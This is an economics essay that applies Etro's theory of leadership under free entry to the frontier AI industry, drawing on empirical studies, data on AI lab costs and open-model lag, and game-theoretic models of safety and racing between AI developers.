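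If a leader faces free entry and commits first, Etro's theorem implies that the profits from its old product should not affect its research. Makers of hard disk drives did not behave this way. Established producers were slower than newcomers to adopt smaller drives. Using data from 1981 to 1998, *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) attributes at least 57 per cent of the delay to the replacement effect, in which a new product takes sales from the firm's old one. The working paper's estimate was 51 per cent.

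Across five generations of hard disk drives, only about half of the established producers moved to the next size, and those that did moved about two years later than newcomers. In a working paper, Igami (2013) modeled the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, with firms choosing each year whether to enter, leave, adopt the new drive or wait. He estimated the costs that would best explain their choices, then removed one motive at a time and simulated the industry again.

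The gap in the following table is the difference between the share of newcomers and the share of established producers that had adopted the new drive, averaged over the early years. The figures come from the working paper.

| Simulation | Gap in adoption |
|---|---|
| Estimated model | 10.3 percentage points |
| Established producers ignore lost sales of old drives | 5.3 points |
| Firms ignore their influence on rivals | 16.5 points |
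| Established producers lose their cost advantage | 51.7 points |

Established producers could adopt the new drive more cheaply than newcomers could, and they had reason to move early to discourage rivals. Without either advantage, they would have been even slower to adopt it. The motive to discourage rivals did not last. In the model, an established producer's chance of adopting the new drive in a given year rose to 37 per cent in 1988, just before demand took off, and then fell to 1 per cent. By then about a dozen firms were making the new drive, and joining them no longer seemed worthwhile. This suggests that the threat of entry can make an incumbent innovate sooner while it can still get ahead of entrants, but that their arrival can discourage it.

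This study is relevant to entry because newcomers joined the industry, but it doesn't test whether a leader outspends each follower. It counts every producer of the old drive as an incumbent, and it explains when firms adopted a known design, not how much they spent on research. Still, the importance of sales of the old drive suggests that at least one of the theorem's conditions failed. For instance, the established producers may not have been able to commit first, or potential entrants may have differed too much for entry to hold the pace of innovation fixed.

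### A leader with one known rival

The market for personal computer processors is very different. Intel and AMD made 95 per cent of the processors, and several smaller firms tried to enter in the 1990s and early 2000s but failed. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, modelled this market using prices, sales and chip performance from 1993 to 2004. They estimated how much buyers cared about quality and how efficiently each firm turned research into better chips, then simulated the industry without AMD.

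"Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?" finds that processors would have improved 4.2 per cent faster if Intel had been alone. Chips hardly wear out, so a monopolist has to keep improving them to persuade owners to replace them, and without AMD, Intel could have charged much more for each replacement. The average price would have risen from about $194 to $297. Customers would have been worse off by about $12 billion a year despite the faster progress.

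Research investment would have doubled, from $830 million a quarter for the two firms together to almost $1.7 billion for Intel alone, even though the speed of innovation would have changed only modestly. Returns to research diminish so sharply in this model that a leader could greatly increase its effort without noticeably speeding up progress.

Goettler and Gordon do not present this as a general law. Two competing firms would innovate faster than a monopolist if enough new customers were entering the market, or if buyers cared more about quality and less about price. The result is also only as reliable as the model, because no one observed Intel without AMD.

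Igami's *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* returns to hard disk drives from 1996 to 2016, when the number of producers fell from about a dozen to three. It finds a plateau-shaped relationship between competition and innovation, so beyond some point an extra competitor makes little difference to innovation. The relationship also varied over time and with firms' productivity.

Both studies concern established rivals that watched one another closely. They help predict what a leader would do if it gained or lost a known competitor, but neither tests how a leader responds to free entry.

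### Easier catching up and weaker protection

The Intel study also bears on copying, because Intel and AMD licensed much of their technology to each other. Goettler and Gordon assumed that a firm that is behind can improve more cheaply than the leader because it can learn from the leader's work. They then simulated two equally capable firms and varied how much whichever firm was behind could learn.

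When the rival could learn from the leader at the level estimated for the real industry, the leader did less research as the rival caught up. When the rival could learn nothing, the leader did more research as the gap narrowed, and most when the rival was one step behind. Losing the lead is much more serious when it is hard to regain. In the simulations, being ahead was worth about $75 billion more than being behind when the firm behind could learn from the leader, and over $300 billion more when it could not.

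Yet removing this learning altogether did not produce the fastest progress.

| How much the firm behind can learn | Pace of innovation |
|---|---|
| As much as in the real industry | 20 per cent below a monopolist's |
| About 40 per cent of that | 11 per cent above a monopolist's |
| Nothing | 30 per cent below a monopolist's |

When the follower could learn little or nothing, it eventually gave up, and the leader then reduced its effort. A moderate amount of learning kept the follower in the race without making the lead worthless. This agrees with the earlier argument that a close rival spurs a leader on only if the leader can still pull away. But the simulations include only two firms, and under free entry another follower might replace the one that gave up.

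Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patent Rights and Innovation by Small and Large Firms*, studied how losing a patent affected firms' later patenting, using decisions by the United States appeals court that handles patent disputes. The court assigns judges at random, which helped them separate the effect of losing a patent from other differences between the firms. Owners who lost a patent later took out 50 per cent fewer new patents on average.

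This does not necessarily contradict the model in which a leader works harder if rivals can copy only its old product. A firm that loses in court may also expect weaker protection for its next invention, which would reduce its incentive to innovate. Or it might keep doing research but stop relying on patents.

The average also obscures a difference between small and large firms. Galasso and Schankerman conclude that patents are an important stimulus to innovation by small firms, but they found no evidence of a similar effect on how much large firms innovate. A large firm may have other ways to profit from its discoveries, such as an established brand or a sales network that a copier cannot easily match. In that case, copying would greatly reduce a leader's research only if it threatened those advantages too.

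## How well does the frontier AI industry fit the model?

A company can enter the AI industry by selling access to an existing model or by trying to build a better one. Selling access is fairly open, because anyone with enough chips can download an open-weight model and charge customers to use it. Fireworks, one company that does this, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day by August 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts this at twice the volume OpenAI's developer service was handling at the end of March.

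Followers in Etro's model pay the entry cost for a chance to make the next innovation. A company that only hosts other firms' models has not joined that race, although it may reduce what the last winner earns. Copying could therefore add many sellers of current models while leaving the race for the next one almost as hard to enter as before.

### What it costs to reach the frontier

Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimates how much computing power developers used to train their models and combines each model's test results into a single capability score. The table compares two closed models from 2025 with two open-weight models that Chinese companies released a few months later.

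The last column is a rough estimate of the cost of renting chips for the final training run. It uses a late-November price of $7.19 an hour for an Nvidia B300 chip, from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), and assumes each chip sustains a million billion operations a second.

| Model | Release | Training computing (trillion trillion operations) | Capability score | Chip rental for the final run |
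|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 | $1 billion |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 | $130 million |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 | $8 million |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 | $12 million |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the computing. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI calls its figures for the two closed models speculative, and Grok 4 used far more computing than GPT-5 for a lower score. Training methods also improved in the meantime, so copying explains only part of the reduction in computing, perhaps a small part.

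The final run is also a small share of what a frontier developer spends. Epoch AI finds that most computing at AI companies goes to experiments, even at MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese followers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026, according to its share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). That is more than 70 times the estimated cost of GPT-5's final run. The $9.7 billion covers experiments, failed attempts and work on several models, but not researchers' pay.

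Followers have much less revenue. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models. Anthropic spent that much on research computing about every two days. But Z.ai can afford more than its revenue suggests, because investors valued it at $65 billion by July 2026 and it was planning to raise more money.

### What a copy buys

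Downloading an open-weight model costs almost nothing, but serving it to many customers takes a lot of chips. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). It still planned to publish the weights, which would let firms with more chips host the model.

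Someone who stole a model would also avoid the cost of training it. But theft has no market price, and the thief would not get the chips to run the model or the people who know how to improve it.

Distillation saves less. Epoch AI guesses, on patchy evidence, that it could cut the computing a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. If distillation cut a follower's needs to a quarter of the leader's, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing would still have only 40 per cent of what it needed.

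A distilled model may also pick up some abilities better than others. The British and American testing institutes found in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason, though this is conjecture.

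None of these routes gives a follower the leader's next model. Epoch AI points out that even a follower that understood a leader's new methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. The leader can also keep its best models to itself or offer them only to selected customers, which leaves followers less to distill.

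Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's discoveries. Absorption closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it helps less as the follower gets closer and cannot take it past the leader. In the main scenario, the follower starts six months behind, and 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's discoveries. It would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped work, but only 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader. Gan assumes the 12 months and derives the 81 per cent partly from it, so neither figure is evidence about real companies. The drop to 4.4 months illustrates how much a follower's own research matters in such a model.

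Copying therefore seems to lower the cost of selling current models far more than the cost of joining the race for the next one. In Etro's terms, it may reduce the prize more than the entry cost, since the winner of each race soon faces competitors selling similar models at lower prices.

### How far behind are open models?

How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights, and it grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

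Most other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several, including one from a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on cybersecurity, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate for the same field. CAISI (2026) evaluated a single open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

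| Estimate | Date | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Semafor, cybersecurity | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, general ability | April 2026 | About 8 months |

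Public tests probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models*, which covers 17 tests, finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public data and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, even without meaning to. Raschka adds that companies may have reached their scores in private before releasing a model, so a leader's head start may be longer than any of these figures.

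A follower can also catch up in one field and not in another. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that only ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the American leaders on key tests. But the government testers found Kimi K3 well behind on cyber tasks, so this doesn't contradict Amodei's estimate.

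The general lag has been fairly steady. Epoch AI put it at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a gap that resets with every round of releases. An earlier comparison by Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones continuously since 2023, by four to fourteen months.

This record fits poorly with a model without memory, in which any follower that enters should sometimes win. In the earlier example with an entry cost of 1, followers won four races in five. Many of the companies behind open models have stayed close to the frontier but seem to have had little chance of reaching the next level first.

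### Do leaders commit before followers choose?

Long contracts for computing resemble the laboratories that Etro gives as examples of commitment. Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November 2026 lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due within a year and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Kahn notes that Anthropic owes much of its cloud spending regardless of how much it uses. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company also plans its own data centres.

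Such contracts are hard to undo, and rivals can read about them in a public filing. They are also risky for the leader. Amodei has explained that Anthropic must arrange computing years before it knows how much revenue it will bring. Too little computing could send customers to competitors, and too much could leave the company unable to pay. He said the company therefore plans for low growth, near the tenth percentile of what it thinks possible.

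But the contracts commit Anthropic to buying computing, but not to using it for research. In Gan's model, a developer can use the same chips to serve customers, improve its models or study safety, and real chips are similarly flexible. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and $2.4 billion on serving customers, so it had plenty of research capacity that it could have moved to serving customers. A leader facing free entry is tempted to cut research this way once followers have stayed out. Its commitment to research is more believable if customers don't want the extra capacity, because the chips then have no better use.

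This also places AI research between the two kinds of cost in the theory. Anthropic's spending on computing resembles an up-front cost because the company cannot easily escape what it owes under its contracts. But it also resembles an ongoing cost, because Anthropic cannot sell the computing time it uses for experiments and gives up those sales for as long as the race continues.

### How long does being first pay?

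An AI leader's prize is what it earns before rivals match its model, plus whatever customers keep paying it afterwards. The first part can be large even when the lead is only a few months. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams 2026) reports that the company's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion and then $16.8 billion over the first three quarters of 2026. Its revenue for the first half comfortably exceeded its spending on computing for research and customers combined, though it also had salaries and other costs to cover. Open models were only about four months behind at the time on Epoch AI's general measure.

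Customers seem to pay most for what cheaper models cannot yet do. Mozilla reports that in September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a general index and cost 60 per cent as much. It finds that both kinds of model can handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours, but open models reach tasks of eight to twelve hours about four months after closed ones. Mozilla promotes open-source AI, so it has an interest in the comparison. Its chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

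If that is right, a leader keeps earning a premium only by extending the range of tasks that its model alone can do, and each extension earns that premium for a few months. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) asks how long American companies can charge top prices when Moonshot sells Kimi K3 for much less, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may have to cut prices. Cloutier and colleagues describe a wider fear that models will become a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leaders' margins.

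A leader may keep customers after it loses its technical lead. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note for investors, puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to twelve months but argues that switching costs last longer. Businesses have built Anthropic's coding tool into the way they test and release software, so replacing the model alone would not move them to another supplier. Switching costs, like an established brand, would protect some of a leader's income when followers copy its technology.

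The contracts offer less protection. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn reports that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted future revenue, while the company disclosed at least $475 billion in cloud commitments in its prospectus. Williams calculates that it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its computing commitments, so it is betting that the prize will last.

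Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 147 per cent to about 45 per cent in the third quarter. Kimi K3 appeared at the start of that quarter, but the figures don't show whether customers switched to it. Williams regards the cause as an open question.

### How many leaders are there?

At least three companies are close to the front. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch AI's capability index (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon was slightly lower, level with Claude Fable 5.1.

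Etro's theory can allow for several leaders, as long as some followers still enter. If nobody else has a realistic chance of building the next frontier model, the leaders face a fixed number of rivals, and a leader can then slow the race by holding back.

The industry probably lies between these cases. Amazon, with an open model six months behind, has the money and data centres to make a serious attempt, and investors have given Z.ai a high valuation despite its small revenue. But there are few such candidates, and each would noticeably speed up the race, so Etro's theorem is only a rough guide here.

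AI may also make a lead more durable. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as describing a plan to speed up the company's research with AI and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. Epoch AI notes that developers with more computing power can run more copies of the best models as researchers, so their lead could grow even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. Winning one race would then improve a company's chances in the next. Theories in which an experienced firm discourages its followers would fit such an industry better than theories in which past progress doesn't affect a firm's chances.

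### Measures that make entry more expensive again

US export rules restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent the same chips in other countries. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. Anyone supplying American chips to a data centre abroad now needs an export licence if the centre gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, or 330 of the newer B200s.

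A cluster of 750 H100s is small by frontier standards. If each H100 sustained 400 trillion operations a second, the cluster would need more than seven months to repeat the final training run of Kimi K2.5, not counting any experiments. A developer might spread its work over several data centres, but this would make training harder to organize.

The Business Times reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. This would increase Moonshot's average lag behind the frontier even if it were just as close at each release, because an open model falls further behind until its successor appears. For example, if Moonshot is always two months behind on release day, its average lag is five months with a release every six months and eight months with a release every twelve.

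The chip rule had been in force for only a week, so its effect is a forecast, but action against distillation appears to have delayed a release already. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, and one of the newspaper's sources blamed the delay partly on better safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic. The same source thought the chip rule could push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

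Copiers blocked by one company may turn to another. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, Moonshot switched sources after OpenAI and Anthropic blocked it. A leader therefore pays the full cost of protecting its models, but the benefit depends partly on whether other leaders protect theirs.

Chip rules and safeguards against distillation affect different parts of the model. Chip rules mainly raise the entry cost, because a follower needs computing power for its own research no matter how much it has copied. They raise it only for some followers, and not for Amazon, for example. Safeguards against distillation make catching up more expensive, but they also protect the prize by keeping cheap imitations off the market for longer. Neither measure can withdraw open weights that people have already downloaded.

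### Which assumptions hold?

| Assumption | Fit in late 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Several firms can lead at once | Holds | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models of similar strength |
| Leaders commit before followers choose | Holds in part | Contracts fix how much computing a leader buys, but not how much goes to research |
| The winner takes the prize | Holds in part | Revenue is large, but open models follow within months and many customers can leave |
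| Followers enter until none expects a profit | Holds for selling current models, fails for building the next | Copies are cheap, while research takes computing that few firms have |
| Followers are alike | Fails | They differ greatly in computing, and chip rules bind only some of them |
| A lead gives no advantage in the next race | Probably fails | Leaders use their own models and larger stock of chips to speed up research |

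## Does a faster race mean less care?

Etro's models do not account for care, because every discovery in them is equally safe. A leader that outspends its followers may be hiring testers as well as researchers, so the theorem does not show that it takes less care. Answering that question would require a model in which the chance of harm depends on who wins.

The illustrations below add this chance to Etro's race with flow costs. The extension and its figures are based on his equations but do not appear in his papers. The settings are the same as in the running example, with a prize of 10 and an entry cost of 1.

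### A careful leader among careless followers

Suppose a discovery by the leader causes a disaster with probability q_L, and a discovery by a follower does so with probability q_F. A disaster costs the leader D, whoever causes it. Followers ignore the loss, perhaps because they are small and have little to lose. The leader's expected payoff is then

[h(z)(V + (q_F − q_L)D) − z] / p − q_F D − F.

The term q_F D is the loss the leader would expect if it stayed out and a follower won. The leader cannot change that term, and free entry fixes the overall pace p. The leader therefore acts as if the prize were V + (q_F − q_L)D.

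Let D be 20, q_F be 0.3 and q_L be 0.1. The leader behaves as if the prize were 14, so it raises its arrival rate from 5 to 7 and its spending from 25 to 49. Each follower still spends 20.25. A careful leader that expects careless followers thus has a reason to race, because winning prevents a more dangerous firm from winning.

In this example the leader's reasoning is sound. Without the leader, the chance that the discovery ends in disaster would be 30 per cent. It is 26 per cent if the leader spends 25 and 24 per cent if it spends 49, and the discovery comes no sooner. But to spend more, the leader only has to believe that it is safer than its followers. If its true risk is also 30 per cent, the extra spending leaves the chance of disaster at 30 per cent.

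This motive also remains when the leader cannot commit to its budget, whereas the leader's reason to outspend the followers in the original theorem disappears. Here, a leader that chose its budget at the same time as everyone else would still spend about 36.

A leader that knew it was more dangerous than its followers would do the opposite. Leading earns so little in this race that a difference in risk of more than a quarter of a percentage point would keep it out altogether. Few companies, though, are likely to think they are more dangerous than their followers.

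If the entry cost falls to 0.5, the leader behaves as before and still spends 49, but the pace doubles and the leader wins half as often. The chance of disaster rises from 24 to 27 per cent, and any disaster comes in half the time.

### When care slows the leader down

So far we have assumed that the leader gives up nothing by taking care. Now suppose it gives up a fraction c of its speed for safety, so that spending z produces an arrival rate of (1 − c)√z. If it wins, it causes a disaster with probability q_L = 0.5(1 − c), which is 50% when it takes no care.

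The pace is still fixed, so the leader chooses c to make

(1 − c)(V + (q_F − q_L)D)

as large as possible. The solution is

c = 1 − V/D − q_F,

or zero if that is negative. With a prize of 10 and a loss of 20, care is 0.5 − q_F.

| Followers' risk | Leader's care | Leader's risk | Leader's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 10.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 25 |

The leader takes less care the more dangerous its followers are. Slowing down for safety makes a follower more likely to win, which does little good if the followers are reckless.

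In the first two rows, the leader ends up more dangerous than its followers and spends less than they do. But its place in the race is worth only 0.13 in the first row and 0.41 in the second. Both values are below the entry cost of 1, so the leader would take part only if it had already paid that cost.

The formula for care includes the prize but not the entry cost, so cheaper entry alone doesn't make this leader less careful. Copying could easily both shrink the prize and let in less careful followers. If the prize falls from 10 to 8, the leader gives up a further tenth of its speed for safety, because winning is worth less and a disaster would be just as bad. If followers are less careful, the leader takes less care too.

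The leader abandons care entirely in the last row because of the assumed formula. If care were more effective, with q_L = 0.5(1 − c)³, a leader facing followers with a risk of 0.5 would give up about a fifth of its speed, halve its risk to 0.25 and spend 35. It would both race harder and take more care than a leader with no fear of disaster.

### What changes if followers bear the loss too?

Whether the risk of a disaster deters entry depends heavily on whether a firm can escape the loss by staying out of the race. Suppose a disaster costs every firm 20, including those that never entered. If all firms are equally dangerous, the loss has no effect on entry, because somebody will make the discovery and the risk is the same whoever does.

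The loss does have some effect on care. In a race made up of identical followers with the same choice between speed and safety, each one gives up a fraction

c = 1 − 2(V − F)/D

of its speed. That is only 10 per cent, and the pace falls from 24.75 to about 20. If each firm instead pays 20 only for a disaster that it causes itself, as under a liability rule, the 2 in the formula disappears. Care rises to 55 per cent and the pace drops to about 1.5.

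The entry cost does matter here. When it falls to 0.5, followers that share the loss reduce their care from 10 to 5 per cent, because a follower's place in the race is worth less and it loses less by ending the race. The leader takes its followers' risk into account, so its care falls too, from roughly 5 per cent to 2.5. Cheaper entry can therefore make a leader less careful through its effect on the followers. The effect is small with these numbers, and no published evidence establishes its size for real firms.

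### Is a leader still good for welfare?

Etro's argument that a leader raises welfare, by 0.01 in the running example, leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose the leader ignores disasters, spends 25 and has a risk of 0.5, while its followers have a risk of 0.3. Its presence raises the chance of disaster from 30 to 34 per cent. A disaster that did outsiders 0.25 of harm, a fortieth of the prize, would cancel the gain. The careful leader described earlier instead lowers the chance of disaster, and its presence benefits outsiders by far more than the profit it earns.

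Disaster risk raises a larger doubt about whether free entry is good for society. If the expected harm from a discovery exceeds its benefits, halving the wait for it makes society worse off, and a leader facing free entry cannot lengthen the wait.

### More competitors, or more reckless ones?

Economists and AI researchers have built several race models that do include safety. The best known is in *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013; journal version 2016). Each team has some ability at building AI and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety. The highest score wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. The model also has a number called enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing to another. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

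When all the teams know one another's abilities, the most able team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity. At an enmity of 1, cutting the lead from 0.3 to 0.05 cuts the winner's safety level from 0.3 to 0.05. This is the most direct argument that copying makes the leader less careful, because a follower that closes the gap forces the leader to give up safety to stay in front, even though the same team wins.

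In this model, adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, partly because the top two are then likely to be closer in ability. If abilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. But adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With an enmity of 0.5 and abilities ranging from 0 to 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

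Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that knowing more about rivals' abilities tends to raise the danger. But in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive.

A different assumption about disaster reverses the effect of the number of players. In Polborn's (2025) *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions improve its chance of winning, but if anyone goes past an unknown critical level, everyone suffers. The danger depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions, so a player with tighter ones reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In any equilibrium where players do not randomize, they all choose the same level,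 and the player that values winning most determines how safe that level can be.

The risk of catastrophe is then highest with two players, as long as no player values winning more than it fears disaster. With more players, a small reduction in care is less likely to decide who wins, while disaster is just as bad for each of them. In Polborn's numerical example, the prize is worth a tenth as much as avoiding disaster, and a technological edge is nearly decisive. His formula gives a 42 per cent chance of catastrophe with two players and 32 per cent with five. These figures are for the safest equilibrium in each case, but there is also an equilibrium in which every player is as reckless as possible.

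The extra players in that comparison are no more eager than the first two, but free entry doesn't guarantee this. In the version of the example where an edge matters less, two players run a risk of 6.7 per cent. If a third joins that values the prize half as much as avoiding disaster, the same formula gives a risk of 22 per cent. Free entry might improve safety by adding players but still do harm overall by admitting one reckless player whom the others have to match.

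*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and care. When a fixed total of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, which raises the risk that the eventual discovery is disastrous. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for the winner.

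Dziuda explains this last, seemingly irrational result in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago: a firm that drops out still suffers if someone else causes a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. For the same reason, a shared loss did little to discourage entry in the illustration above.

More resources per firm always bring the discovery sooner, but they lower the risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raise it when there are more. According to the Harris School's account, giving firms more resources can improve safety when few are competing, because they then have enough for both speed and care. Restricting computing power might therefore make a small group of leaders less careful.

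### When waiting is itself a form of care

In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, unlike in the illustrations, time alone improves safety. Each lab does some safety research whatever its speed, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous level of capability. Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger for a lab to accept the delay.

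If one rule set the same research share for every lab, the answer would be the monthly interest rate r, because delay costs the industry only time. A lab deciding for itself demands a reduction of

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is N times r because each lab counts only its own share of the danger. The second is the prize it might lose to its rivals. With three labs, a common rule requires a reduction of 0.25 per cent a month, and a racing lab requires 8.3 per cent.

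Another lab raises this hurdle if the industry's total danger at a given speed does not depend on how many labs there are.

| Number of labs | Required reduction per month | Share of computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

If each lab instead adds a fixed danger of its own, it takes all of that danger into account no matter how many other labs there are. By Gan's formula, the hurdle then peaks at three labs and falls to 8.0 per cent with four and 7.5 per cent with five. The total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, because more labs could cause a catastrophe.

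The direction of these results is more informative than their levels, which are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that three labs spend half their computing on capability research.

Safety work can also lead labs to speed up. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing, the labs respond by raising their capability research share from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent, but under a common rule with the same safety share it would be 4 per cent. A lab may thus do more safety work while taking less care over how fast it advances, which a count of its safety researchers would not show.

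If every lab published all its capability findings at once, rivals could copy them and no lab could get ahead, so speed would no longer help a lab win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance the frontier for every lab, so each would face the full danger of its own work. In Gan's example, labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set. AI would take 69 months instead of 18 to go from automating programming to surpassing human experts, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent.

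Leaks and distillation fit this ideal poorly. They take time, and the leader still profits from being ahead in the meantime. Information also flows mostly from leader to follower, so a follower can learn from the leader while keeping its own findings secret. This one-way copying might weaken the leader's reason to hurry without weakening the follower's. Gan adds that labs may keep some research private, and that published findings reach foreign rivals.

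A leader could also share knowledge in exchange for a rival's restraint. In the model from *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When technological leadership is very valuable, this deal can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between the two. A laggard that could copy those discoveries anyway would presumably have less reason to accept the deal.

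### Can rivals hold back without an agreement?

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which might stand for progress in making AI controllable, rises at a steady rate. If the more capable firm passes it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

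When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high enough, both firms always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may race or advance together only as fast as safety does, depending on what each expects the other to do.

One of the numerical examples lies in this middle range. By its equations, two level firms each get a value of 0.40, in units of their starting profit, if both keep to the safe pace and 0.34 if both race, so both would prefer restraint. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing too.

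Restraint here can require a leader to give up its lead and wait for its follower, so that the two can go on together from a level position. This works because the follower, once level, also has a lot to lose. If firms can see each other's models only after release, a long enough delay may destroy the arrangement in the middle range, since a firm that cheats can build up a lead before anyone responds.

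Armstrong and colleagues, Polborn, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and Gan all take the number of firms as given, and Fudenberg and Koh fix it at two. Because none of them allows free entry, their models can show what happens when a tenth firm joins nine others, but not whether it would join or whether another firm would replace one that held back.

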